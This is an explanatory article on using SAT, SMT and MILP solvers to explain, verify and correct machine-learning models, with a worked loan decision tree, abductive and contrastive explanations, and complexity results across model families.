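# Automated reasoning for explaining, verifying and correcting machine-learning models

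## Learned models as objects a solver can reason about

Automated reasoning is the field of computer science that builds programs that derive conclusions from formal statements, with a proof of each conclusion. Engineers have long used it to check chip designs and software, but its use on machine-learning models is more recent. A trained model is a fixed mathematical function, and for many kinds of model, one can write that function as logical or arithmetic constraints relating the output to the inputs. A program called a solver then searches for an input that satisfies those constraints and an extra condition, or proves that none exists. Depending on the condition, the answer can establish why the model gave a certain output, what would have changed it, or whether any input leads to an output that breaks a rule. Related methods change the model so that the rule holds.

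Solvers are attractive because they can prove claims about a model. The best-known explanation tools run a model on sampled inputs and fit a simpler description to the results, but that description can be wrong about the model. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, a survey of the logical approach, Marques-Silva (2022) mentions an explanation of a refused bank loan that was equally consistent with an approved one. Ordinary testing has a similar gap because it covers only the inputs someone thought to try.

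### Decision trees and the loan example

A classifier takes a value for each of a fixed set of features and returns one of finitely many classes. In Marques-Silva's notation, it is a function κ from feature space, the set of all combinations of feature values, to the set of classes. An instance is a pair (v, c), where v is an input and c = κ(v) is the class the classifier assigns to it.

Decision trees are the easiest classifiers to turn into formulas. Each internal node tests one feature, each branch represents one outcome of the test, and each leaf assigns a class, so every input follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf. Joining the test outcomes along each path with "and", then joining the paths that end in the same class with "or", gives a formula that is true for exactly the inputs in that class.

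A small tree for granting loans will serve as an example throughout. It comes from CRIL's *Rectification for Decision Trees*, part of the documentation for PyXAI, a Python library that Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *PyXAI*, present as a tool for both explaining and correcting tree-based models. (CRIL is a computer-science laboratory in Lens, France.) The tree has three features: annual income I in thousands of dollars, whether the applicant has a permanent position (PP), and whether the applicant has repaid a previous loan (R). It has eleven nodes, six of them leaves, and it accepts an applicant exactly when

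(I > 30 and (PP or R)) or (20 < I ≤ 30 and R).

Someone with an income of 25, a permanent position and a repaid loan therefore gets the loan, because they satisfy the second half of the formula. The tests divide applicants into twelve kinds, and the tree accepts five of them, so a patient reader could check any claim about the tree by hand. This quickly becomes impractical for larger trees. In the same documentation, a tree trained on a data set about reoffending uses 46 distinct yes/no conditions, which give about 70 trillion combinations, including impossible ones.

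### SAT and SMT solvers

A SAT solver (for "satisfiability") takes a formula over true/false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Suppose the bank wants to know whether the loan tree ever accepts someone with an income of 20 or less. Each of the tree's four conditions (I > 30, I > 20, PP and R) becomes a variable, and the solver receives the acceptance formula and the requirement that "I > 20" be false.

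The solver first returns an impossible applicant, who is accepted with an income over 30 but not over 20, because nothing in the formula links the two income variables. A domain theory, which is a set of constraints that rule out impossible combinations of feature values, fixes this. *Rectifying Binary Classifiers* (Coste-Marquis and Marquis, 2023) gives a parallel case in which an income below 20 implies an income below 30. Once the formula also contains "if I > 30 then I > 20", the solver proves that no solution exists, so the tree never accepts anyone with an income at or below 20, whatever the other features. The standard way to prove a claim about all inputs is to have the solver search for a counterexample and show that none exists.

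Modern SAT solvers search by trying out values for variables, and each time they reach a dead end, they derive a new constraint that keeps the search from failing again for the same reason. Marques-Silva reports that they routinely decide formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses, where a clause is a list of conditions, at least one of which must hold.

SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers extend the search to statements about numbers and other structured objects. An SMT solver can keep I as a number, so the link between "over 30" and "over 20" follows from arithmetic, and a solution gives an actual income. Domain theories are still needed for facts that arithmetic does not supply, such as a rule that nobody can belong to two age groups at once.

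### ReLU networks, LP and MILP

A neural network arranges neurons in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a non-linear function to the result. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A network can classify inputs by having one output per class and choosing the class with the largest output, or by dividing the range of a single output into classes. Marques-Silva's smallest example has one neuron and two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It predicts class 1 when max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, 0) is above zero, which is equivalent to the logical formula "x₁ or x₂".

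The second running example has one input and returns a number, with no classes involved:

f(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2.

This network is taken from Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, without the original's third neuron, which matters only for negative inputs. At x = 0.5 the second neuron outputs zero and f is −0.5. At x = 1.5 both neurons are active, and f = −1.5 + 0.5 = −1. In general, f(x) = −x between 0 and 1, and f(x) = −1 between 1 and 2. The intervals [0, 1] and [1, 2] are the network's linear regions, the parts of input space on which it is one linear function.

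Within a single linear region, questions about the network are linear programs (LPs). An LP is the problem of finding real numbers that minimise or maximise a linear expression while satisfying a list of linear inequalities. For example, to check whether f can fall below −1, an LP solver minimises −x subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and finds −1. On [1, 2] the output is constant at −1, so f never falls below −1 on either interval, and two small calculations have covered infinitely many inputs. But each ReLU neuron can be on or off, so n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns and as many regions, which is too many to check one at a time in a large network.

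Mixed-integer linear programming, or MILP, puts the on/off choices into the problem itself by requiring some variables to be whole numbers, often just 0 or 1. Write z for x − 1, which lies between −1 and 1 on this domain, and h for the second neuron's output. With a switch s that is either 0 or 1, four inequalities capture the neuron exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ s, h ≤ z + 1 − s.

The switch s forces h = z when s = 1 and h = 0 when s = 0. The first neuron needs no switch because x is never negative here. A MILP solver searches over the switches and uses LPs to discard groups of settings at once. An SMT solver can take the same network as a set of either-or conditions, "h = z and z ≥ 0, or h = 0 and z ≤ 0".

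### Forests and boosted trees

In practice people often combine many decision trees. In a random forest, each tree is trained on a different random sample of the training data, and the forest predicts the class that most trees output. In boosted trees of the common XGBoost style, each leaf carries a positive or negative weight, and the sum of the weights of the leaves that an input reaches determines the class. For two-class problems, Coste-Marquis and Marquis convert any boosted model into a random forest with weighted votes. They replace a tree whose leaves carry p different weights with p copies, one per weight, and each copy outputs 1 only at the leaves with its weight. The conversion takes little computation and lets some methods for forests carry over to boosted trees.

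The sum or the vote also makes a forest harder to reason about than a single tree, because the forest's output depends on how the paths of all its trees interact, whereas a single path explains the output of one tree.

### What "hard" means

Computer scientists measure such difficulty by how the running time grows with the size of the problem. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves every case of it in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. Such problems are called tractable. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. Satisfiability is in NP because one can check a proposed solution by plugging it into the formula. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. Linear programming is in P, while satisfiability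 and the yes/no version of MILP are NP-complete.

No one had settled whether P equals NP by late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation that AI might do so. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, held roughly that the worst cases of satisfiability take time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI announced in October that its models had disproved it, according to *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (Science Official, 2026). Disproving the hypothesis does not make satisfiability tractable, because many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential.

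How hard it is to decide whether any input makes a model output class c depends on the type of model. For a single decision tree, a solver can find a leaf labelled c and trace the path back to the root, which takes time proportional to the size of the tree. For a random forest, the problem is NP-complete. Marques-Silva's short proof turns any formula of n clauses into a forest. Each clause becomes a small tree that outputs 1 when the clause holds and 0 otherwise, and another n − 1 trees always output 0. A majority of these 2n − 1 trees outputs 1 only when all n clause trees do, which happens only when the input satisfies the formula. A fast method for solving the problem on forests could therefore also be used to decide satisfiability quickly.

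NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the cases people care about are often much easier. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, treats NP-completeness as a starting point for trying other approaches, now that good tools solve many practical cases of satisfiability and mixed-integer programming. Marques-Silva goes further and holds that problems intractable in theory hardly ever prove so in practice, which is too strong a claim for neural networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur find that using an SMT solver to find better weights for a network soon becomes infeasible, even with very few neurons. How hard a problem is in practice depends on both the model and the task.

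### Asking about a model and changing it

People wanted programs that could explain themselves and take correction well before learned models became dominant. The expert systems of the 1970s stored knowledge as hand-written if-then rules and could justify a conclusion by listing the rules behind it. One of them, MYCIN, developed at Stanford, diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, describes a companion program, TEIRESIAS, with which a doctor could trace a wrong diagnosis to its source. In the worked session, the doctor rejects the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. TEIRESIAS displays the rule responsible, which had applied only because the organism's category was unknown, and then shows that no existing rule could have established the category. The doctor types in the missing rule. (Davis had deleted it beforehand to stage the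 fault.)

Building the rules was the weak point. Davis estimates that a single knowledge base took several person-years, and Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Knowledge Engineering*, call the work a bottleneck. The expert and programmer repeated a six-step cycle of editing rules and re-running old cases, and the rules turned out to be less independent of one another than the designers had assumed. The explanations were also limited, because a list of the rules that fired revealed little about the system's goals or strategy, as Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) recount in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*.

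Learning from data removed much of that labour, but it also removed the readable rules. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, called for proposals to make learned models explainable. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) envisaged users who would understand a system's decisions, its strengths and weaknesses and its future behaviour, "and perhaps how to correct the system's mistakes". *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) also treats correction as optional, listing correctability under "Extra Credit" in its evaluation framework.

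Coste-Marquis and Marquis quote the same aim and observe that correction has received less attention than explanation, probably because it is trickier. They distinguish queries, which extract information without changing the model, from transformations, which change it. Verification is a query, and so is the search for an abductive explanation, a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. Transformations include rectification, which makes a classifier comply with an expert's rule, and provable repair, which adjusts a network's weights until it meets a precise requirement. Retraining on corrected data is also a transformation, but it doesn't guarantee that the new model will get even the corrected case right. Some transformations have purposes other than fixing errors. For example, in *A Rectification-Based Approach for Distilling Boosted Trees into Decision Trees*, Audemard,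 Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025) use rectification to turn boosted trees into a single tree that is easier to read.

The applicant with an income of 25 illustrates both kinds of operation. In CRIL's scenario, the tree accepts this applicant, and a bank employee objects that the bank should refuse anyone earning 30 or less. One query can identify which facts about the applicant led the tree to accept, and another can find every kind of applicant for whom the tree breaks the employee's rule. Someone must then change the tree to stop it from accepting them.

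## Computing why a prediction was made and what would change it

The loan tree accepts the applicant with an income of 25 because of that income and a previously repaid loan. Given these two facts, the applicant's permanent position makes no difference. Neither fact is enough alone, because the tree refuses someone who has repaid a loan but earns 15 and someone who earns 25 but has never repaid a loan. Income and repayment together therefore form an abductive explanation of the decision. Each is also a contrastive explanation, because changing it alone could have led to a refusal.

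For larger models, a solver has to work this out, which requires exact definitions. An applicant with an income of 35, a permanent position and a repaid loan illustrates these definitions further, because the applicant qualifies in two ways.

### The two definitions

Let (v, c) be an instance of a classifier κ, and let X be a set of features. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, calls X a weak abductive explanation if

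for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

Such a set is sufficient for the prediction: whatever happens to the other features, the class stays c. It is an abductive explanation, without the "weak", if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. A set Y is a weak contrastive explanation if

for some input x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

A set of features Y is a contrastive explanation if changing the values of only those features can change the predicted class, and no smaller subset of Y is enough to do so.

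For the applicant with an income of 35, the abductive explanations are {I, PP} and {I, R}. An income of 35 guarantees acceptance when combined with either a permanent position or a repaid loan. The set {PP, R} is not sufficient, since the tree refuses anyone who earns 15. The contrastive explanations are {I} and {PP, R}. The applicant could have been refused with a different income, or with neither a permanent position nor a repaid loan. Both definitions fix income at exactly 35, although any income over 30 would work equally well. Later work replaces exact values with ranges.

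Although the first definition covers every input and the second requires only one, a solver can test both by searching for an input that agrees with v on the fixed features and belongs to another class. If no such input exists, the fixed features are sufficient. Otherwise, the remaining features form a weak contrastive explanation.

Marques-Silva points out in his earlier survey that n checks are enough to tell whether a sufficient set of n features is minimal, even though the set has 2ⁿ subsets. Adding a feature to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient. So if any smaller subset were sufficient, the set would also stay sufficient after losing just one feature. It is therefore enough to test the removal of each feature separately. The same holds for contrastive explanations.

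### Where the definitions came from

Two research groups arrived at the abductive definition in different ways. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) studied classifiers that compute the probability of a class and output "yes" when it reaches a threshold. They first compiled the classifier into a decision diagram, which is like a decision tree whose branches can rejoin, and then extracted explanations from the diagram. They called these PI-explanations, short for "prime implicant". In logic, a prime implicant is a minimal combination of conditions that guarantees that a formula is true.

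Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, kept the model as a set of constraints and queried a solver. They objected that a compiled diagram can be exponentially large and that the existing compilation method covered only Bayesian networks. Their approach works for any model that can be written as constraints a solver can handle. Once a diagram has been compiled, however, many later questions about the model take little time to answer. Marques-Silva describes the two proposals as independent and their definitions as equivalent, although the solver paper cites the compilation paper.

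*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) then introduced the contrastive definition. An observation from social science motivated it: people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else.

### Finding one explanation

The simplest way to compute an abductive explanation is to try doing without each feature. The 2018 algorithm of Ignatiev and colleagues works as follows:

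1. Fix every feature at its value in v.
2. Free one feature, and ask the solver for an input that agrees with v on all the features still fixed but belongs to another class.
3. If the solver finds such an input, fix the feature again. If the solver proves that there is none, leave the feature free from now on.
4. Move to the next feature, and stop when each has had one turn. The features that are still fixed form an abductive explanation.

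On the loan tree, suppose the features are tested in the order income (I), permanent position (PP), repayment (R). When income can take any value, the solver finds a refused applicant who earns 15, so income stays in the explanation. When the position can vary instead, the solver proves that nobody with an income of 35 and a repaid loan is refused, so the position is dropped. When repayment can vary as well, the solver finds a refused applicant who earns 35 but has neither a permanent position nor a repaid loan, so repayment stays. After three calls to the solver, the explanation is {I, R}.

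If the program tries to free repayment before the position, it drops repayment and returns {I, PP}. Both explanations are correct, and which one the applicant receives depends only on the order. Ignatiev and colleagues present this choice as a convenience, since a user may prefer some explanations to others. It also lets whoever runs the program influence what the explanation mentions. A bank that would rather not mention repayment histories can try to free that feature first, and the explanation will leave it out whenever a sufficient set without it exists.

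One pass through the features is enough. If freeing a feature lets the solver change the class while many others are fixed, freeing it will also do so when fewer are fixed, so a feature that was needed when it was tested will still be needed later.

The reverse procedure computes a contrastive explanation. It starts with every feature free and tries to fix each one in turn, keeping it fixed if some input of another class remains. In the order I, PP, R, fixing income at 35 still allows a refusal. Fixing the position as well would rule out every refusal, so the position stays free, and so does repayment for the same reason. The features left free form the explanation {PP, R}. In the order R, PP, I, the procedure returns {I}.

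Ignatiev and colleagues reported in 2020 that abductive explanations are harder to find than contrastive ones. Some algorithms find a contrastive explanation with a number of solver calls that grows logarithmically with the number of features, while every known algorithm for finding an abductive explanation can need one call per feature. How long each call takes depends on the type of model.

### Why the two kinds determine each other

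The same paper proves that, for a given instance, the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any element would leave it sharing nothing with at least one of them. All the explanations of one kind therefore determine all those of the other.

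This holds for the loan tree, where the applicant's contrastive explanations are {I} and {PP, R}. A set that hits both must contain I and either PP or R, so the minimal hitting sets are {I, PP} and {I, R}, which are the two abductive explanations. Conversely, a set that hits both abductive explanations must contain either I or both PP and R, so the minimal hitting sets are {I} and {PP, R}, the contrastive explanations.

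In general, suppose a set X contains no feature of some contrastive explanation Y. Then the features in Y can change while X stays fixed, and changing them can change the class, so X is not sufficient. Conversely, if X is not sufficient, some input agrees with v on X but belongs to another class. The features on which that input differs from v include a contrastive explanation, and none of them are in X. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly those that contain at least one feature of every contrastive explanation, and the abductive explanations are the sufficient sets from which no feature can be removed. The same reasoning with the roles exchanged shows that the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that contain at least one feature of every abductive explanation.

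The theorem covers only the question "why this class and not any other?". If the bank could also refer applicants to a loan officer, an accepted applicant might ask why the tree didn't refer them instead. A solver can find explanations for this by searching only for inputs in the "refer" class, but those explanations need not be the hitting sets of the abductive ones.

### Diagnosis, contradictory formulas and abduction

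The proof in the 2020 paper is one line long because Raymond Reiter had already proved the underlying result in a 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty systems. Reiter considered a device made of components and a logical description of how it behaves when they all work. If the device misbehaves, the assumption that every component works contradicts the observation. A minimal conflict is a smallest group of components that cannot all be working. A diagnosis is a smallest group whose failure would remove the contradiction. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts.

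Marques-Silva's survey translates explanation into these terms. Each feature becomes a component, which "works" if it has its value in v, and the observation is that the class is something other than c. Suppose a clerk finds a refusal in the file of someone recorded as earning 35, with a permanent position and a repaid loan. If the tree ran correctly, the record must contain a mistake. The income and the position cannot both be right, nor can the income and the repayment, so these pairs are the conflicts. The possible diagnoses are that the income is wrong or that both other entries are wrong. The conflicts are the abductive explanations, and the diagnoses are the contrastive ones. Marques-Silva concedes that the translation is somewhat artificial.

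The same structure appears in the study of unsatisfiable formulas. The model and the requirement "the class is not c" are written as hard constraints, which must hold, and each feature gets a soft constraint "xᵢ = vᵢ", which may be dropped. Together these constraints have no solution, because the input v belongs to class c. A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a group of soft constraints that contradicts the hard ones, but no longer does if any member is removed. A minimal correction subset (MCS) is a minimal group of soft constraints whose removal makes the rest satisfiable. The MUSes are the abductive explanations and the MCSes are the contrastive ones. This match is the most useful of the connections in practice, because algorithms for finding MUSes and MCSes had already been refined for years and need only small changes to explain a classifier. They also work with SMT solvers, so features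 can be numeric.

The name "abductive" comes from a third line of work. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it, as when a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. In the formal version that Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob published in 1995, a problem consists of a background theory, a set of possible hypotheses and a set of observations. A solution is a set of these hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, implies the observations. In Marques-Silva's 2026 talk, the theory is the encoded model, the hypotheses are the statements "xᵢ = vᵢ", and the observation is that the class is c. Any set of these hypotheses is consistent with the theory, because the input v satisfies all of them at once. This problem is simpler than a doctor's because the hypotheses are already known to be true, such as that the applicant's income is 35,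 and the only open question is which of them are enough to imply the class.

### Listing every explanation

A prediction may have many explanations, and a user may want them all. Ignatiev and colleagues' 2020 procedure lists both abductive and contrastive explanations together by adapting an algorithm for listing MUSes, known as eMUS or MARCO. In each round, it picks a candidate set of features that is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations found so far and contains no abductive explanation found so far. The solver then looks for an input of another class that agrees with v on the candidate's features. If there is none, the candidate is a new abductive explanation. Otherwise, the procedure takes the features on which the input differs from v and shrinks them to a new contrastive explanation. When no candidate remains, both lists are complete.

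The loan tree takes five rounds:

| Round | Candidate to fix | Solver's answer | New explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | refused: income 15, no position, no repaid loan | contrastive {I}, after shrinking |
| 2 | {I} | refused: income 35, no position, no repaid loan | contrastive {PP, R} |
| 3 | {I, PP} | no refusal possible | abductive {I, PP} |
| 4 | {I, R} | no refusal possible | abductive {I, R} |
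| 5 | none left | | |

A sufficient candidate never needs shrinking. Removing any feature would leave it with no features from one of the contrastive explanations already on the list, so it would no longer be sufficient.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested this on boosted trees they trained on six public data sets, with 50 trees per class and a depth of 3. They used an SMT solver to list every explanation of every prediction.

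| Data set | Prediction | Abductive, average | Contrastive, average | Average time (s) | Longest time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income over $50,000 | 9.4 | 11.9 | 1.4 | 13.1 |
| Lending | loan turns bad | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Recidivism | released prisoner reoffends | 16.4 | 21.1 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
| Compas | defendant reoffends | 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| German | bad credit risk | 59.2 | 66.8 | 16.9 | 193.0 |
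| Spambase | email is spam | 8.1 | 10.6 | 2.9 | 23.1 |

Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that listing all the explanations takes a couple of seconds at most on average, but the German credit data are a clear exception, requiring about 750 solver calls for a typical prediction and several thousand for the worst one. It is also unclear how a loan applicant would use 59 explanations. The contrastive explanations were more numerous but shorter, averaging 1.4 to 3.6 features across the data sets, against 1.9 to 7.5 for the abductive ones. The researchers suggest that people may find these shorter explanations easier to use.

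Even a partial list of explanations can be informative. In another experiment, the same team trained boosted trees to distinguish real handwritten digits from fakes generated by a neural network, and listed contrastive explanations starting with the smallest. For a real image of a 6, changing one pixel at the edge was enough to change the prediction. The generator often left a few grey pixels near the edge of its images, which real digits rarely have, and the classifier had learned to use them to detect fakes.

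### Smallest explanations

An abductive explanation is irreducible but not always the shortest. Shih and colleagues give an example with a small classifier for university admissions. Its four yes/no features are work experience (W), being a first-time applicant (F), passing the entrance exam (E) and a good grade average (G). A student with all four is admitted, and the decision has three abductive explanations: {W, G}, {W, F, E} and {F, E, G}. If the deletion algorithm frees W first, it drops W, cannot drop any of the other three and returns {F, E, G}, even though {W, G} is shorter.

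All three sets guarantee admission, but not by any particular margin. The classifier admits students whose estimated probability of belonging to the "admit" class is at least 0.5. With W and G fixed, that probability never falls below 0.90, but with W, F and E fixed, a poor grade average lowers it to 0.56.

To find a smallest explanation, one can run a loop like the one for listing explanations, but always propose a smallest hitting set and stop at the first one that is sufficient. Every sufficient set must hit all the sets collected so far, so none can be smaller than the current candidate. Ignatiev and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2018 that skips the shrinking step. Finding a smallest explanation this way can take exponentially many solver calls in the number of features, while deletion needs one call per feature. The problem is a level above NP, so it would probably remain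 hard even for a machine that could instantly answer any satisfiability question.

Shih and colleagues have a shortcut for monotone classifiers, in which changing a feature from "no" to "yes" can never turn an acceptance into a refusal. In admissions, which is one such case, they look for the smallest sets of a successful applicant's "yes" features that would still secure admission if every other feature were "no". They prove that these sets are exactly the shortest abductive explanations. Finding them on a compiled diagram takes time proportional to the diagram's size, though building the diagram may be slow.

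Even the shortest explanation can be long. Shih and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican, they found 30 abductive explanations, and the two shortest contained nine votes each. None of the classifier's decisions had an explanation with fewer than nine votes.

### Features that occur in some or all explanations

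People often ask whether a particular feature, such as the permanent position, played any part in the decision. A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation of the instance, and necessary if it occurs in all of them. For the applicant who earns 35, all three features are relevant, but only income is necessary. For the applicant who earns 25, the permanent position is irrelevant and the other two features are necessary.

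Relevance can be defined using either kind of explanation, because a feature occurs in some abductive explanation exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one. Marques-Silva derives this from the hitting-set theorem. Necessity does depend on the kind of explanation, because a feature can occur in every abductive explanation without occurring in every contrastive one. Income is such a feature here, since it is missing from the contrastive explanation {PP, R}.

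One solver call can test whether a feature is necessary. The solver holds every other feature fixed and searches for an input of another class. If one exists, every sufficient set includes the feature. If none exists, the other features are sufficient, so some abductive explanation omits it. As noted in the 2020 paper, the necessary features are those that each form a contrastive explanation alone, so one can find them all without enumerating explanations.

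Relevance is harder to decide. A feature is relevant if removing it from some sufficient set makes that set insufficient. The solver has to search through sets of features and, for each one, check that no input with the same values for those features gets a different class. For random forests, Marques-Silva describes a method in which one SAT solver proposes sets and another looks for counterexamples. Each failed set adds a constraint that narrows the next proposal. This was orders of magnitude faster than giving a solver the whole problem as a single formula with existential and universal quantifiers.

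### Contrastive explanations and counterfactuals

Many programs explain a decision with a counterfactual, a description of different circumstances that would have changed the outcome. Researchers sometimes use the term interchangeably with "contrastive explanation", but a contrastive explanation gives less information. For example, if the tree refuses an applicant with an income of 25, a permanent position and no repaid loan, the contrastive explanations are {I} and {R}. The first means that some other income would have secured the loan, but it does not specify which, and a lower income would not have helped.

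*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) compares this with the account of counterfactuals that the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970. On that account, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when, among the situations where A is true, B is true in all those closest to the actual one. For classifiers, closeness can be measured by the number of features that differ. The closest accepted applicants are those who differ from this one only in having an income over 30, and the one who differs only in having repaid a loan. Together they yield the counterfactual "if the income were over 30 or the applicant had repaid a loan, the tree would accept".

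To compute this, a program must find all the closest inputs of another class, whereas a contrastive explanation needs only one such input, at any distance. For the accepted applicant who earns 35, {PP, R} is a contrastive explanation even though it changes two features and {I} changes only one. Measuring distance by the number of changed features also treats incomes of 31 and 300 as equally close to 35, though an applicant would not.

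Ignatiev and colleagues propose an intermediate form, the conjunctive counterfactual explanation. Its three parts are a contrastive explanation, a witness that gives the new values, and a support, which is a set of other features that must keep their old values for the change to work. For the refused applicant, one such explanation changes the income to 35 and has the permanent position as its support. The tree accepts the applicant with that income and position, whether or not they have repaid a loan.

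To compute one, the program first finds a contrastive explanation and a witness, here the applicant with an income of 35. It then runs the deletion algorithm on the witness to find which features guarantee the new class. It can skip testing the features that just changed, because if one of them could go back to its old value, a smaller change would have been enough. The features outside the contrastive explanation that survive deletion are the support.

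The team tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 data sets. With boosted trees, it took 2.1 seconds on average and always finished. A program that listed all the closest counterexamples reached its five-minute limit on 428 of the predictions, and when it finished, it found as many as 17,697. The team also compared the method with DiCE, a popular tool for generating counterfactuals, set to produce one altered input per prediction. DiCE was faster on boosted trees, taking about half a second, but changed slightly more features, an average of 2.3 compared with 2.0.

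The extra guarantee is more useful when it leaves more features free. In the boosted trees, 58% of the features could take any value without undoing the new prediction. In small neural networks trained on the same data, 17% could, and for more than a fifth of the predictions the guarantee covered only the witness itself. Choosing a witness further from the boundary between the classes cut the share of such predictions to about 12%.

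## Which questions are tractable for which kinds of model

The deletion algorithm's running time depends mainly on how long each solver call takes, which depends on the kind of model. For a decision tree, searching for an input of another class is easy enough to do without a solver.

### Why decision trees are easy

In a decision tree, changing an instance's features changes its predicted class only if the new input reaches a leaf with a different label. For each such leaf, the instance fails the tests on one or more features along the path. If any of these features is fixed at its value in the instance, the leaf cannot be reached. If they are all free, they can take the values the path requires, so the leaf can be reached. A set of features is therefore sufficient for the prediction exactly when it includes at least one of the failing features for every such leaf.

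With its income tests at the top, the loan tree has three opposite leaves for the accepted applicant who earns 35 and meets both other conditions:

| Path to the refusal | Features that block it |
|---|---|
| I ≤ 20 | I |
| 20 < I ≤ 30, no repaid loan | I, R |
| I > 30, no permanent position, no repaid loan | PP, R |

The two abductive explanations found earlier, {I, PP} and {I, R}, each contain a feature from every row. The contrastive explanations are the lists that contain no other list, here {I} and {PP, R}. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) uses this argument to find one abductive explanation in polynomial time and to list every contrastive one. A tree has at most one contrastive explanation per opposite leaf, but the number of abductive explanations can be exponential.

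The argument assumes that free features can take any combination of values, but a domain theory may forbid some combinations. Izza and colleagues therefore also give a version in Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if A and B, then C". Checking whether a set of such rules is satisfiable takes linear time, so the problem stays polynomial after adding a domain theory of the same form, such as "if I > 30 then I > 20".

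A smallest abductive explanation is harder to find, because the program must find a smallest set that contains at least one feature from every list. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove that deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists is NP-complete, even for decision trees.

### How the other models compare

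*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) compares seven families of classifier on nine queries, for yes/no features and two classes. Three of the queries ask for explanations. The other six concern a whole class: how many inputs belong to it, which ones, which features all of them must have, which features make no difference, whether changing a feature from no to yes can ever move an input out of the class, and how far the class extends from a typical member. All nine queries are tractable for decision trees but NP-hard for the other six families, which include decision lists, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network.

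The next table combines these theorems with others. Its "global rule" column covers rules that no input with certain feature values gets a certain class, such as "never accept anyone without a repaid loan". "Above NP" marks problems a level harder than NP.

| Model | One abductive | Smallest abductive | One contrastive | Listing explanations | Global rule | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
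| Decision tree | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial | contrastive: polynomial in total; abductive: slightly more than polynomial for each | polynomial | Izza and colleagues; Barceló and colleagues |
| Linear, naive Bayes | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial for each | polynomial | Barceló and colleagues; Marques-Silva |
| Monotonic | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial | one SAT call for each | polynomial | Marques-Silva |
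| Decision list | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | Audemard and colleagues |
| Random forest, boosted trees | NP-hard | above NP | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | Audemard and colleagues |
| ReLU network | NP-hard | above NP | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | Barceló and colleagues |

A linear classifier adds up one weighted term per feature and compares the total with a threshold. A program can test whether a set of fixed features is sufficient for the prediction by setting every other feature to its least favourable value and checking whether the total still passes the threshold. It can find a smallest explanation by fixing features in order of how much each could lower the total, largest first, and stopping once the set is sufficient. The same method works for a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies one probability per feature, because taking logarithms turns the product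 into a sum.

Some questions, however, are harder for linear models than for trees. Suppose the bank wants to know how many kinds of applicant with a permanent position the model would accept. For a tree, a program can add up the number of matching combinations of feature values that reach each accepting leaf. For a linear model, Barceló and colleagues show that the count is as hard as counting the solutions of any satisfiability problem, because it includes counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. An exact count is still feasible when the weights are small whole numbers, and a close estimate is always feasible. Under standard assumptions, neither method works for ReLU networks.

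The same paper also compares shallow and deep networks. Ordinary complexity classes cannot separate them because the problem is already hard with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore use a finer classification that treats the number of changed features as a small separate quantity. They show that finding a small change that alters the prediction is strictly easier with 6 layers than with 36, assuming that the finer classes really differ. The result covers networks whose weights have few digits.

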